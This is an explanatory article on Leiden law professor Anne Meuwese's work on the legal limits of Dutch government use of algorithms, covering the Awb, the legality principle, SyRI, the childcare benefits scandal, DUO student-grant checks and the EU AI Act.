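# Anne Meuwese on legal limits to government use of algorithms

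## Anne Meuwese and the Dutch law on government decisions

Anne Meuwese is a Dutch legal scholar and professor of Public Law and Governance of Artificial Intelligence at Leiden University. She studies how public authorities use algorithms, from software that calculates a benefit to models that select people for a fraud check, and how constitutional and administrative law can limit that use. Administrative law governs the dealings between authorities and the people whose benefits, permits, taxes and fines they decide on. Dutch authorities have used computers for such decisions since the 1980s, but few lawyers took much interest until the childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax authorities wrongly treated thousands of parents as fraudsters.

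### Career and publications

Meuwese studied lawmaking before she turned to AI. Leiden awarded her a doctorate cum laude in 2008 for a thesis on impact assessment in the European Union, the practice of estimating what a law will do before legislators adopt it. After postdoctoral posts in Antwerp and Exeter, she moved to Tilburg University in 2010 and became professor of European and Comparative Public Law there in 2013. She has held her Leiden chair since 1 November 2020, according to the university's announcement, *Anne Meuwese appointed Professor of Public Law & Governance of AI*. In her work on both subjects, she regards constitutional and administrative law as means of influencing how public bodies behave. On that view, a sound legal principle can still fail if it never reaches the people who build and run the systems.

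Anne Meuwese of Leiden University lists publications that begin with EU impact assessment and shift towards algorithms around 2020, when she wrote a note on the court judgment about SyRI, a Dutch system for detecting benefit fraud. She wrote much of her later work with others. She has written on European AI regulation with the administrative lawyer Johan Wolswinkel, and on strengthening the Dutch General Administrative Law Act (Awb) with O.A. al Khatib, M.H.A.F. Lokin and R.J.H. Bruggeman. She also wrote with J. Parie and A. Voogt about "algoprudence", a body of published judgments on individual algorithms that grows case by case, like case law.

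Since January 2026 Meuwese has led a research project with Francien Dechesne on the AI Act, the EU regulation that sets requirements for AI systems according to their risk. Courts have yet to interpret the Act's norms, and the project examines how the groups that work with it interpret them in the meantime. Her other current project, WetSuite, helps legal researchers analyse large collections of legal texts by computer. Leiden University has announced a book in Dutch for early 2027 on generative AI (systems that produce text, images or other content on request) in government and the law.

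### The Awb and the formal decision

The Algemene wet bestuursrecht (Awb), the General Administrative Law Act, contains the general rules on how Dutch authorities take decisions and how people contest them. Its central concept is the formal decision (*besluit*), which Article 1:3 defines as a written decision by an administrative authority that contains a legal act under public law. Awarding a benefit or refusing a permit is a formal decision because it settles what someone is legally entitled to, unlike an internal note that a file looks suspicious. "Written" includes electronic messages. In *Netherlands*, a survey of Dutch law on automated decisions, Verboeket and van den Brink (2026) cite an Amsterdam court that accepted a screenshot of a digital notification.

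Dutch law separates general rules from individual decisions. A general binding regulation applies to everyone who falls under it. A policy rule (*beleidsregel*) is also general, and sets out how an authority will use a power it already has. An individual decision (*beschikking*) applies such rules to one case, such as an application for a benefit. The distinction determines where a person can bring a complaint. Administrative courts hear challenges to individual decisions, and may examine the rule behind the decision when they do. Direct challenges to a general rule must usually go to the civil courts.

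The same goes for anyone who wants to challenge an algorithm. Verboeket and van den Brink explain that neither an authority's choice to use an algorithm nor the running of the software is itself a formal decision. An applicant can therefore ask an administrative court to annul a decision that came out of a system, but an organisation that objects to the system itself has to sue in the civil courts. The leading Dutch rulings on automated decisions come from both kinds of court.

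All this rests on the legality principle, which requires government action that binds people to be based on rules made through democratic legal procedures. A benefits official, for example, cannot invent an extra condition for a payment. But statutes often give an authority discretion over how it acts, and Dutch lawyers generally assume that this includes the choice of tools. No general statute authorises the use of algorithms. Verboeket and van den Brink report that, on the prevailing view, authorities may use them to support their tasks unless the law provides otherwise. Nothing in the Awb prevents a formal decision from being fully automated. In some fields legislators have created a specific legal basis, occasionally after the algorithm was already in use.

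An authority that uses this freedom must still prepare its decision with care under article 3:2 Awb, which means gathering the relevant facts and interests. Under articles 3:46 and 3:47 it must have sound reasons and state them. The consequences of a decision also may not be out of proportion to its purpose. Legislators wrote these provisions mainly with human decision-makers in mind. An official who has weighed a case can normally explain the outcome, but with software somebody may have to work out the reasons afterwards. A proposed change to the Awb addresses this problem.

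Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation restricts fully automated decisions. In *Artificiële intelligentie en bestuursrecht*, her overview article on AI and administrative law, Meuwese (2022) judges that the Dutch implementing statute has considerably weakened this restriction, because it contains a general exception for automated decisions that involve no profiling.

A person who disagrees with a formal decision first lodges an objection with the authority, normally within six weeks, and the authority then reconsiders the case. If that fails, the person can appeal to a court. Meuwese sees a basic weakness in this system, because the benefits scandal showed that people cannot contest an injustice they do not know about, and certainly not within six weeks. Many people also find objection and appeal hard to manage, which she sees as a reason to deal with unusual cases properly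 in the first decision instead of leaving them to these remedies.

### Rule-based and data-driven algorithms

A rule-based algorithm applies rules that people have written. For a speeding fine, for example, the software compares the measured speed with the limit and looks up the fine for the difference. A data-driven algorithm uses a model derived from patterns in past data. Meuwese uses the textbook example of software that sorts pictures of dogs from pictures of cats. People supply labelled examples, and the software adjusts its model until it can classify new pictures, without anyone writing a rule about ears or snouts. In another variant, the software receives many unlabelled animal pictures and produces its own groupings, probably only some of which will match human categories.

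She argues that both rule-based and data-driven algorithms are hard to reconcile with the legality principle. Programmers who turn a legal provision into rule-based code have to interpret it, even when it is tightly drafted. Data-driven algorithms pose a harder problem because their developers build them to find regularities, not to apply legal norms. Experts can reconstruct the steps such a system took, but the work is slow, and the system may have changed by the time they finish. Authorities face a dilemma because rule-based software is transparent but rigid and handles unusual cases badly, while data-driven software could in theory adapt to those cases. But data-driven software may be biased or poorly explained, and in her words it breaches legality "almost by definition". Both types move discretion from the official who handles a file to the people who design the system, a shift that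 Marlies van Eck, Mark Bovens and Stavros Zouridis described in 2018.

Meuwese qualifies the strong phrase "almost by definition" in a lecture from the same year, *De Constitutionalist en de puzzel van algoritmische besluitvorming* (2022). She points out that people decide what to do with the patterns a system finds. An authority can bypass the democratic procedure by treating a pattern as a norm and applying it to individuals, or it can follow the procedure by passing the pattern to policymakers as a research finding.

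Data-driven systems also make it harder to distinguish general rules from individual decisions. A model can produce a "rule" so specific that it applies to almost no one but the person in question. In Meuwese's deliberately far-fetched example, a driver with a record of aggression gets a lower speed limit or a higher fine than other drivers. Such a norm falls somewhere between a regulation and an individual decision, and she warns that it could escape the legal requirements for both. Still, some return to individual conditions could be welcome, because authorities have for years moved conditions from individual decisions into general regulations for efficiency, which also weakens legal protection.

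Meuwese prefers a broad definition of AI that is not limited to data-driven systems. In 2022 she adopted the one in the European Commission's draft of the AI Act, which covered software that pursues objectives set by people and generates output such as predictions, recommendations or decisions. Its list of techniques included logic-based and ordinary statistical methods alongside machine learning. She argues that authorities often start with a simple technique and develop it into something more advanced, so regulators need to be involved early. In her view, a narrow definition also draws attention to futuristic scenarios and away from practices that already cause problems. The broad definition still implies some degree of independence, and she concedes that software for speeding fines or student finance counts as AI only on the widest possible reading.

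The final AI Act moved away from that draft by defining an AI system as one that operates with some autonomy and infers from its input how to generate output. Software that only executes rules written by a programmer does not fit this definition well, no matter how much harm it can do, so the general rules of the Awb matter even more for such software.

### What is known about government use

Nobody has a complete count of the algorithms that Dutch authorities use. In 2022 Meuwese called the picture hazy despite several inventories, partly because researchers define AI differently and partly because often only the IT department knows that an algorithm exists. TNO, a Dutch research organisation, found 74 AI applications in government in 2019, 165 in 2021 and 266 in 2024. It narrowed its definition between the first two scans, so the doubling by 2021 if anything understates the growth. Meuwese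 found the purposes more informative than the totals. Almost all the systems in the 2021 scan helped to prepare decisions rather than take them, but this offers limited reassurance because the Awb attaches most of its safeguards to the formal decision.

The Court of Audit, which examines central government's spending and performance, surveyed 70 organisations in 2024. They reported 433 AI systems in current or past use. According to the full Dutch report, the Algemene Rekenkamer's *Focus op AI bij de rijksoverheid*, 120 were in actual use and another 167 were experiments. About two-thirds of the systems mainly served internal processes, such as converting speech to text. Both the full report and its English summary, the Netherlands Court of Audit's *AI deployed chiefly to increase efficiency of internal processes* (2024), state that the organisations had not weighed the risks of more than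 half their systems and, for 35% of those in use, did not know whether the system worked as expected. The Court saw an incentive to label systems "minimal risk", because organisations apply the label themselves and it spares them extra requirements.

Since then generative AI has spread. A study for TNO by Hoekstra, Bruijne and colleagues, *Overheidsbrede Monitor Generatieve AI* (2025), found 81 applications in the first half of 2025, of which 34 were at municipalities and 37 were already in daily use. Civil servants were the intended users of 63, often through an internal chatbot for general office tasks. The government's summary, Digital Government's *Government-wide Monitor on Generative AI* (2025), presents this as growth from 8 to 81 in a year. That comparison needs some care, because the 8 comes from the 2024 scan, which covered AI of every kind, while the later study searched specifically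 for generative AI. Organisations had also become more willing to talk about it, as the researchers explain in TNO Vector's *Much greater openness and collaboration within government on GenAI*. On the other hand, the 81 exclude individual civil servants' use of chatbots on their own initiative.

The most recent figures come from the Algorithm Register, a public website where authorities describe the algorithms they use. On 5 June 2026 its *Dashboard* (2026) showed 513 affiliated organisations and 1,450 descriptions, up from 1,034 in July 2025. It listed 41 algorithms as high-risk AI systems and 653 as "impactful". Amsterdam had published 69 descriptions, while Zwolle had joined but published none. Registration is voluntary for now, so the increase may mean that authorities are using more algorithms or just that they are reporting more. Only 5% of the AI systems in the Court of Audit's survey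 were in the register.

The entries have gaps too. Gemeente.nu's *Algoritmekader vaak papieren werkelijkheid, ingekochte algoritmes blinde vlek* (2026), a news report from October, describes two investigations by the central government's audit service. The auditors looked at 37 entries from ten national organisations and found the field for impact assessments empty in two-thirds of them. Outsiders could not follow a third of the entries, and five of the ten organisations had no procedure for registering algorithms they had bought. The second investigation concerned the government's guidance on responsible algorithms, which concentrates on AI and gives less coverage to other algorithms, including automated risk selection. Meuwese's broad definition was supposed to prevent this kind of omission.

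### Her question

Meuwese asks what public law should do about a technology that can both serve its aims and defeat them. One of those aims is to prevent arbitrariness, so that the outcome of an application does not depend on which official handles it. Software can help with that, and data analysis can reveal prejudice in past decisions, but a system can also reproduce the prejudice on a larger scale and hide it where it is hard to correct. Her 2022 lecture gives an example in which these benefits and risks are hard to separate. The Dutch immigration service had been criticised for ethnic profiling through a risk model for employers of skilled migrants. The fault lay in a variable that somebody had added by hand, and the service looked to more automation for the remedy. Meuwese fully accepts the principles of the democratic constitutional state as norms but doubts their power to regulate,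 especially in the stages before a formal decision, which lawyers are not used to examining. She distinguishes four responses: ignoring the development, prohibiting such systems, regulating them, or redirecting the technology to make government itself more transparent and responsive. She expects the answer to lie mostly in a mix of the last three.

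## Unemployment benefit rules written as software: the legality principle

*De A is van algoritme* (al Khatib, Lokin and colleagues, 2024) rewrites two articles of the Dutch Unemployment Insurance Act (*Werkloosheidswet*) as instructions for a computer, to show where software that only applies a statute starts to pose a problem for the legality principle. Meuwese is one of the four authors, and the step-by-step analysis comes from Ola al Khatib's doctoral research. The example is fictitious. At the UWV, which pays unemployment benefits, an official still judges the condition that causes the problem.

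### From statute to code

Article 15 of the Act gives unemployed employees a right to benefits if they meet the conditions in the articles that follow. Article 16 defines who counts as unemployed, with a test of working hours and a requirement that the person be "available to accept work".

To translate a statute into software, someone first writes decision rules in ordinary language that are either true or false in every case. Statutes are often ambiguous and rarely contain such a rule word for word. A programmer then turns the decision rules into code. For article 15, the code is a single line, which ChatGPT wrote in Java for the paper. If the variable "unemployed" is true, the program reports that the employee is entitled to benefit, and otherwise that the employee is not. The article leaves the authority no discretion, because anyone who meets the conditions must get the benefit.

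That variable is hard to give a value. Software handles the hours test well because it is a calculation, but no database has a field for being available to accept work, so somebody has to replace the phrase with facts that a computer can check. Al Khatib and colleagues suggest registration with an employment agency, or a certain number of job applications in a certain period. These criteria are sensible, and they note that similar ones can be derived from court rulings. However, an official or a judge can give the number of applications less weight when the circumstances call for it, while a program can do so only if someone specified those circumstances beforehand.

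Choosing the criteria is therefore a way of making policy. Article 16 does not specify whether three applications are enough or ten are needed, or whether a phone call to an employer counts. Each of these choices affects who receives benefits, without any change to the text parliament adopted.

Suppose the code treats people as available for work if they have registered with an agency or sent four written applications in the past four weeks. Suppose also that a stage carpenter who has just lost her job has done neither. Theatres in her region hire through acquaintances, so she has phoned every workshop manager she knows, and she could start tomorrow. An official who heard this might well find her available. But the program sets "available" to false, which makes "unemployed" false, and the rule for article 15 then generates a rejection letter. Someone who registered with an agency but intends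 to refuse every offer would pass the test. The carpenter can object and have a person look at her case, but only if she realises that the rejection may be wrong.

### Who decides what the statute means

Meuwese had argued two years earlier that even tightly drafted provisions need interpreting, which lawyers easily overlook because they read them with a lot of background knowledge. She cites Arjan Widlak and Rik Peeters, who study government information systems, as observing that the compromises made in turning a statute into software are often implicit and then become fixed in the system. Conversely, legislators sometimes draft a scheme around the data that agencies already hold, especially when they need the scheme quickly, as with the wage subsidies during the coronavirus pandemic. Meuwese thinks the usual remedy, bringing lawyers and programmers together early, helps but cannot solve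 everything.

Designers who take over an official's discretion exercise it once, in advance, for everybody. Al Khatib and colleagues regard decision rules in ordinary language as the ideal, because lawyers and programmers can both check them. In practice, programmers often work from looser specifications, which leave more room for their own interpretations. American research by the legal scholar Danielle Citron suggests that developers deliberately reduce an authority's discretion to a few preset options because that makes automation easier. Al Khatib and colleagues know of no comparable Dutch research, so it is unclear how often this happens in the Netherlands.

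In her inaugural lecture at the Open University, *Digitaal disciplineren anno 2026*, Lokin (2026) describes a real Dutch case in which the translation of law into software went wrong. For years, the UWV made errors in deciding who was entitled to disability benefits and how much they should get. The errors came to light in 2024. A year later, the Court of Audit found that the agency had built statutory rules into its software incorrectly and had failed to update one system when the law changed. Its quality controls included no visible procedure for officials, lawyers and IT staff to translate the law together, or for approving their choices. These were mistakes in applying rules, not interpretations of an open term such as "available", but an agency that misses such mistakes is also unlikely to notice that it has built a debatable interpretation into its software.

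Lokin sees a way to improve this. The tax authorities in particular have developed a method in which analysts document each interpretation of a statute, mark the places where someone must still decide how to use discretion, and test the rules on concrete cases before the software goes live. This work now starts only after the lower house has passed a bill, when it is too late to change a provision that turns out not to work as software.

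### Does uniform software strengthen legality?

Meuwese credits the constitutional lawyer Reijer Passchier with the point that AI may also contribute to legality. Software can apply criteria that the legislature approved in advance, on a large scale and without the whims of individual officials. The public administration scholar Stavros Zouridis reached a similar view in 2000 after studying student finance and traffic fines. According to Lokin, he found that automation can promote legality, legal certainty and formal equality but threatens the openness of legal rules, which allows officials to weigh the interests in a particular case.

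The argument is convincing for the hours test. An official who miscounts or does an acquaintance a favour departs from the statute, and a correct program does neither. The argument is much weaker for availability, because uniformity only ensures that everyone faces the same substitute for the statutory term. If that substitute is too narrow, the program will reject every applicant in the carpenter's position. Al Khatib and colleagues add that the principle of equality can itself require an authority to treat different cases differently. The Council of State, which advises the government on legislation, likewise warned in an unsolicited opinion on digitalisation of a robot-like equality that ignores a person's situation (Raad van State, 2018). Uniform software therefore strengthens legality mainly where the statute already provides something to count or measure.

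### Patterns instead of rules

The fictitious unemployment program at least starts from article 16, whereas a data-driven algorithm would start from past cases. Suppose developers trained a model on thousands of applications, each marked "granted" or "refused". If refusals were more common among people with certain gaps in their employment history, the model might use those gaps to predict the outcome of a new application. Its predictions could be quite accurate even if the condition of availability appeared nowhere in the model.

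In her May 2022 lecture, Meuwese shows how odd such patterns can look to a constitutional lawyer. To enforce the speed limit, an AI system might propose that men who subscribe to a particular newspaper and earn above a certain amount should not drive Teslas. Even if the pattern were real, Meuwese would object that no democratic procedure had produced the norm and that the people subject to it often could not know it. Publishing the norm would help people know it but would not give it a democratic origin.

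Her statement that data-driven decision algorithms breach legality "almost by definition" follows from this. When a rule-based program applies article 16 incorrectly, a lawyer can compare the code with the article and correct it. A model trained on past outcomes is not based on such an article, so its departure from the statute results from the method and need not involve any mistake. The word "almost" leaves room for a model that happens to follow the law, but its steps are so slow to reconstruct that the authority would struggle to prove that it did.

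Meuwese concedes that people choose whether to treat a pattern as a norm. This narrows her claim, because it places the breach in what an authority does with the model. Dutch authorities have so far mostly refrained from the use she has in mind. Al Khatib and colleagues report that these authorities do not take formal decisions directly with data-driven algorithms, and argue that they should not, because a formal decision has to rest on facts about the person concerned, not on correlations among other people's files. Lokin extends the objection to generative AI, even where an official remains in charge. The government is less strict in its guidance. It does not generally exclude generative AI from primary decision-making and instead asks for a risk analysis, although the responsible state secretary told parliament that he knew of no such system taking decisions.

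The concession depends on somebody making a recognisable choice, which is doubtful in the stages before a formal decision. In her inaugural lecture, *Alles wat je altijd al had willen weten over overheidsbesluitvorming*, Meuwese (2023) describes "shadow rules" that arise when authorities use risk scores. In her example, owners of a purple trailer get different treatment because the system has connected purple trailers with risk. People chose to use the system, but perhaps nobody decided that trailers should matter. She also suspects, without giving evidence, that working with AI may make organisations less inclined to account for what they do. This suspicion explains why she thinks humans must be able to exercise their responsibility as well as hold it formally.

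### Norms for one person

The unemployment program has the rigidity Meuwese sees in rule-based software, and it will keep rejecting people like the carpenter until someone rewrites it. A data-driven system might adapt to them. If an authority took that adaptation to its limit, a different norm would apply to each person.

Meuwese has been concerned with this possibility since at least 2017, when she wrote a report on norm-setting in the data age, *Grip op normstelling in het datatijdperk*, for the VAR, the Dutch association for administrative law. Members discussed it on 19 May 2017 with reports by Wim Voermans and Roel Schutgens, and the record of the meeting appeared as the VAR's *Algemene regels in het bestuursrecht*. In her 2022 overview article, Meuwese refers back to the report when she discusses the blurring of general rules and individual decisions, using the example of a personal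 speed limit for an aggressive driver. At that stage she still asked administrative lawyers to consider when data-driven personalised decisions might be possible or desirable.

Three months later she turned to social assistance, the Dutch minimum income benefit. An algorithm could use all sorts of factors to calculate a personal amount for each recipient. Meuwese asks whether this would be an attack on the personal freedom that general rules protect, or the ultimate form of tailoring. The point about freedom comes from the constitutional scholar Ernst Hirsch Ballin, who argues that general rules give citizens a freedom that personalised decisions take away. Either way, she considers the personal amount a breach of legality.

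By 2023 Meuwese's position was firmer. In her inaugural lecture, she says that a state under the rule of law should prevent authorities from deriving personalised decisions from data. She returns to the speed limit to give a more attractive example of such decisions. A self-driving car can analyse its surroundings as it drives, and the safest speed probably varies more than any fixed limit allows, so a fixed limit may no longer be the best rule. Authorities could personalise their decisions in a similar way. She objects that these decisions would bind people without any link to the democratic process, and that equal treatment would become impossible to determine even in theory, let alone guarantee in practice.

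The second reason concerns equality. Two drivers caught at 110 where the limit is 100 can compare their fines, but if each has a personal limit, they no longer share a rule by which to compare them. A defender of the system could answer that the model is the shared rule, since it applies the same formula to everyone, and that social assistance already varies with a person's household and income. But the statute names those factors, so recipients can check them and parliament can change them. Neither is possible with a formula that has hundreds of shifting factors and that no legislature has approved. The equality objection therefore depends heavily on the legality objection, and both would be much weaker against a short, published formula that parliament had adopted. Meuwese does not object to using data to write such rules. In the same lecture, she expects that legislators who can see a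 law's effects in millions of data points could write better rules for particular categories of cases.

### Flagging the unusual case

Meuwese does accept software that finds unusual cases and leaves the decision to a person, an idea she takes from the lawyer Sandra van Heukelom-Verhage. In her version, a flag on an official's screen shows that a case involves a special combination of circumstances, but the official cannot see which ones. The stage carpenter's application would go to an official instead of being rejected automatically, and the official would still decide it under article 16. Meuwese dislikes *maatwerk* (tailoring) as a legal term because it confuses this kind of proportionality with the notion that the law should always give people whatever they feel they are due.

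Hiding the reason presumably protects the applicant's privacy, since the software would have to link a great deal of personal data to recognise an unusual case. It also keeps the official from just adopting the system's assessment. But the official, knowing only that something is unusual, must find out what it is and may miss it. Meuwese acknowledges that such privacy safeguards soon reduce transparency. The flag also raises the earlier dilemma between rule-based and data-driven software. A rule-based flag works only for categories that someone anticipated, and the carpenter's problem arose because nobody had anticipated hers. A data-driven flag could identify her case, but with a greater risk of error.

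She would also use the flags to improve the rules themselves. Cases that look like exceptions may over time turn out to form a category, which means the legislation is at fault. If the system keeps flagging people who find work through acquaintances, the authority can revise its criteria for availability, or parliament can amend the Act.

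## Selecting people for checks: SyRI, childcare benefits and student grants

Dutch authorities already use software to select cases for an official to look at, usually on suspicion of error or fraud, because they cannot examine every application or tax return. The tax authorities, for example, may check a return by hand if the taxpayer has changed figures supplied by a bank or employer, or has claimed a large deduction for medical costs. Selecting a case is not a formal decision, so the Awb regulates it only indirectly.

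### SyRI

The Dutch government used SyRI (*Systeem Risico Indicatie*) to look for benefit fraud, tax fraud and breaches of labour law by linking files that different authorities held. Municipalities, the UWV, the tax authorities and others could form an alliance and ask the Minister of Social Affairs to apply the system, often to a particular neighbourhood. OpenGlobalRights reports that the law let them combine up to 17 broad categories of data, including data on work, tax, housing and past fines. If the risk model indicated an increased risk for a person, the minister sent the authorities a risk report, which meant that the person was worth investigating.

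Several civil society organisations and two writers sued the State in a civil court, and the trade union federation FNV joined them. On 5 February The Hague District Court (2020) ruled in their favour.

The court tested the legislation against Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which allows a government to interfere with private life only if it strikes a fair balance with the interests of the community. The court held that a state has a special responsibility for this balance when it applies new technology. The parties disagreed about what SyRI was. The claimants saw features of big data, while the State said that the system only used existing files. In a response that Meuwese (2020) considers crucial in *Regulating algorithmic decision-making one case at the time*, the court said it could not tell who was right, because the State had disclosed neither the risk model nor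 its indicators. For the same reason, it could not assess whether the State had done enough about the risk of bias. The court concluded that the use of SyRI was "insufficiently transparent and verifiable" and declared the legislation non-binding.

The State had stressed that a risk report had no automatic legal consequences and did not have to lead to a full investigation. According to Human Rights Watch (2020), the court still saw considerable potential for abuse, since people had no way of knowing or challenging scores that the government stored for up to two years. People could in fact ask whether the register contained a report about them, but nobody notified them, and few people would ask about a register they had never heard of.

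In *Social Welfare, Risk Profiling and Fundamental Rights*, Appelman, Ó Fathaigh and van Hoboken (2021) call the SyRI ruling one of the first times that Article 8 stopped an automated system in welfare. Meuwese also considers the link between privacy and data surveillance an important step, but doubts that the ruling reaches far. The claimants had mainly argued that SyRI led to stigma and unequal treatment, which the court treated largely as part of the transparency problem. The court explained why SyRI fell short but did not set conditions for a lawful successor.

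Meuwese was also not much impressed that the government did not appeal. Authorities had not applied for a new SyRI project in a while, a newspaper had reported that the system had yet to uncover a single case of fraud, and an appeal might have produced more concrete limits. The Correspondent, a journalism site, reports that in one location nobody followed up any of the 41 addresses the system had flagged. Meanwhile, the government was promoting a bill that would allow more kinds of data partnerships on an equally narrow legal basis. She thought SyRI was such a clear breach of privacy that the judgment "merely sets the stage for the next judicial battle".

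### Childcare benefits and student grants

Childcare benefit covers part of the cost of childcare, and parents pay the rest as a personal contribution. Until 2020 the tax authorities used a data-driven model to choose which applications for childcare benefit and rent benefit to check. They trained it on past applications that officials had marked as correct or incorrect. Al Khatib and colleagues explain that the model came to treat a small contribution as a risk because officials had found more errors where parents paid one. There is nothing improper about a small contribution, and since the benefit covers more of the cost for parents on low incomes, the indicator probably led to extra checks on poorer families.

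The benefits department had also chosen nationality as a selection criterion, and Meuwese shows how the screen design made this worse. The software had several fields for nationality, which staff had filled in inconsistently, and sometimes the first field was empty. Officials therefore routinely requested all the fields, which could bring up a person's second nationality. Many continued to do so after the department improved the system in 2015.

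The model was only one cause of the scandal. An "all or nothing" approach, under which parents could have to repay the entire benefit over a small discrepancy, had first developed in an ordinary bureaucracy. The selection method helped determine which families this approach affected, and it led to large-scale checks on applications from parents without Dutch nationality.

DUO, the agency that pays student grants, used rules that people had written. Students who live away from home receive a higher grant, and DUO wanted to find those who received it while still living with their parents. One rule, based on experience, selected students whose registered address was farther from their place of study than from their parents' home. The rule can affect some groups more than others even though it does not use a student's origin, for instance if students in those groups more often move to a room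 near their family. When Meuwese gave her inaugural lecture in July 2023, DUO was in the news over discrimination in these checks.

### Before the formal decision

Lawyers tend to find an algorithm less worrying if a person takes the final decision. The Council of State, for example, distinguishes between software that determines the content of a decision and software that advises an official. In her 2022 overview article, Meuwese argues that this line between preparing and taking a decision is becoming steadily less relevant. Selecting people for checks influences what officials look for and find, and so what they decide.

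The 2024 article by al Khatib and colleagues divides selection for checks into six phases to show how this happens. Suppose a student rents a room two streets from her parents and an hour from her university, and receives the higher grant.

In the design phase, DUO's staff write the distance rule. They have more freedom than a programmer who translates the conditions for unemployment benefit, because statutes usually specify who is entitled to something but not whom to check. Staff therefore rely on experience, which may be only loosely connected to the statute. Al Khatib and colleagues give the example of a rule that selects every applicant from one postcode area because officials have found abuse there. For a data-driven model, the designers instead choose which past cases and mathematical function to use. A more complex function can detect subtler patterns, but its results are harder to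 explain.

In the next phase, embedding, the agency decides how officials will work with the results. It designs their screens, decides what other information they see and writes instructions for handling a selected case. Research on predictive policing suggests that staff in more hierarchical organisations depart less often from the software's output.

The software then applies the rule in the selection phase, and the student ends up on a list. In the preparation phase, an official investigates. Inspectors may visit her room or her parents' home, and in at least one case DUO requested travel data from the company behind the public transport card. An official formally decides only in the fifth phase, for example to withdraw the higher grant and reclaim what she has received.

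The sixth phase is legal protection. The student can object and appeal, but the dispute will probably be about whether she lived in the room rather than why DUO selected her for a check. If the inspectors go through her home and conclude that she lives there, she keeps her grant but has no adverse decision to contest.

When software takes formal decisions by itself, the process has only three phases: design, decision and legal protection. Selecting people for checks has more phases because a person remains involved. That involvement is meant to protect people, but it also lengthens the route to the decision. Meuwese's term "shadow rules" fits the distance rule well, since the rule leaves the conditions for the grant unchanged but gives some students a different procedure. Meuwese warns that a harmless-looking characteristic in such a rule may stand in for a more sensitive one, and that in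 some systems the characteristics behind a score keep changing.

She also thinks the preparatory stage gives a false sense of safety, which encourages authorities to use data-driven methods prone to bias, and she cites SyRI as an example. Reports on the childcare scandal show that officials quite often skipped the human check. One explanation, which Meuwese takes from Marlies van Eck, is that people tend to assume somebody else in the chain has got it right.

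### Where to set the threshold

A model that gives each application a risk score still needs a threshold above which an official reviews the file. In the following invented example, an agency receives 10,000 applications, 500 of which contain errors, and compares two thresholds.

| Threshold | Applications selected | Errors found | Selected without an error | Errors missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
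| Low | 1,500 | 400 | 1,100 | 100 |
| High | 400 | 200 | 200 | 300 |

With the high threshold, the agency needlessly checks 900 fewer people but misses 200 more errors. Statistics cannot determine which outcome is better. The legal scholars Yeung and Harkens, whom al Khatib and colleagues cite, found that developers usually set thresholds for efficiency, even in systems for government. They consider this unacceptable where people's rights are at stake, because it is worse for the state to punish an innocent person than to let a guilty one go. In medicine the preference is reversed, because a false alarm is usually less harmful than a disease discovered too late.

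A benefits agency could reply that selection punishes nobody, because an official looks at all 1,500 files and the 1,100 people without errors keep their benefits. This answers the comparison with punishment well, provided the official really looks. But the check can itself be a burden, especially if it involves a home visit, and it falls unequally if some groups are selected more often. Al Khatib and colleagues add that risk scores can reinforce human prejudice later in the process. Someone who opens a file marked "high risk" may read an ordinary mistake as a sign of fraud.

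Officials also cannot correct the opposite mistake, because they never see the files the system passed over. If developers then train the next version only on selected files, they will learn most about the groups they already suspected. The developers of the childcare model reused the files it had selected, but they also added randomly chosen applications. This reduces the problem, though how much depends on the number added.

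### Why single cases hide the pattern

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 1,000 of the 1,500 selected applications come from a minority that submitted 3,000 of the 10,000. One in three minority applicants would then face a check, compared with one in fourteen of the others. A judge hearing a minority applicant's appeal sees only that person's file, which may contain a real error, and may well find the decision lawful.

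In the childcare cases, the courts considered whether individual parents had to repay their benefits, and the effects of the selection method remained hidden. Meuwese says that courts review only a small fraction of all decisions. According to her, even the parliamentary committee that questioned officials under oath found it almost impossible to establish the truth. Ernst Hirsch Ballin says that an administrative court can annul a decision because of a faulty algorithm, but that unequal treatment may take a long time to surface if the rule is part of a general work process.

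The SyRI claimants avoided this problem by challenging the legislation as a whole. That route requires organisations willing to sue. It also requires a treaty right, because Dutch courts may not test statutes against the constitution. Even so, the SyRI court did not get to see the risk model.

### Bans, audits and algoprudence

Hirsch Ballin, Jurgen Goossens and Eva van Vugt therefore want an absolute ban on certain uses of algorithms. A ban applies before anyone has suffered harm and does not depend on a victim noticing it. Meuwese has doubts about broad bans. AI is so hard to define that a ban on developing it could seriously restrict data science and other research. A ban on government use is feasible, but she wonders whether citizens would be better off with a private sector that is technologically far stronger than the state. Enforcement would be difficult too, because digital products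 cross borders easily and organisations can outsource the work.

These objections are weaker against the narrower ban that the three scholars propose, and Meuwese herself includes prohibition in her mix of responses. But it is difficult to decide what to prohibit. A ban on data-driven profiling would have covered the childcare model but not DUO's distance rule.

An authority could also give up profiling and check people at random, which Meuwese mentions as an alternative to extra checks on the tax returns of people with lower incomes. Everyone would then have the same chance of being checked. In the invented example, however, 1,500 random checks would find about 75 errors, compared with 400 for the model. A smaller random sample would still be useful to an authority that keeps the model, because it shows how many errors occur among people the model does not select.

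Meuwese puts more emphasis on having authorities analyse their own decisions. Bias audits can test a system for known forms of discrimination. Process mining, which reconstructs work processes from computer logs, can show where in an organisation people actually take decisions. She would also let software search for patterns that nobody has thought of, since a model can disadvantage a group that the law has no name for. People would still have to judge whether such a pattern is wrong. The Venice Commission, which advises the Council of Europe on constitutional law, similarly saw an opportunity to find bias in past human decisions, because such bias often becomes visible only when someone looks at many decisions together.

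Meuwese does not claim that process mining would have prevented the childcare scandal. In 2022 she knew of only anecdotal evidence that Dutch authorities used it. The analysis can also expose individual officials, so she suggests limited publication of the results. Another weakness is that the authority investigates itself, and outsiders can hardly do it instead because most individual decisions are not public. In her inaugural lecture, she proposed asking students to upload their letters from DUO, with privacy safeguards, so that researchers could build their own collection.

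In algoprudence, the subject of Meuwese's 2024 article with Parie and Voogt, outside experts make judgments that are published, and other authorities can consult them when they face a similar choice. One such report, on risk profiling for re-examining people on social assistance, went to the minister for digitalisation, according to Leiden University. Algorithm Audit, the organisation that published it, later analysed DUO's checks as well. Experts can examine a whole system without waiting for someone to appeal, but their judgments are not binding and depend on authorities being willing to share their data.

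### What the EU AI Act adds

The AI Act creates binding obligations that apply before a system causes harm. It kept the basic structure of the European Commission's proposal, which Meuwese and Wolswinkel (2022) analysed in *Een Wet op de Artificiële Intelligentie?*. The Act prohibits a few uses, such as social scoring. High-risk systems, including many in social security, must meet requirements on data quality, documentation, accuracy and human oversight. The prohibitions have applied since February 2025, and the high-risk requirements take effect later, in phases.

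Meuwese noted in 2023 that the European Parliament had wanted to prohibit risk profiling for administrative offences too. The final prohibition covers only predictions of criminal offences that rest solely on profiling or personality traits, so most ordinary checks on benefits probably fall outside it.

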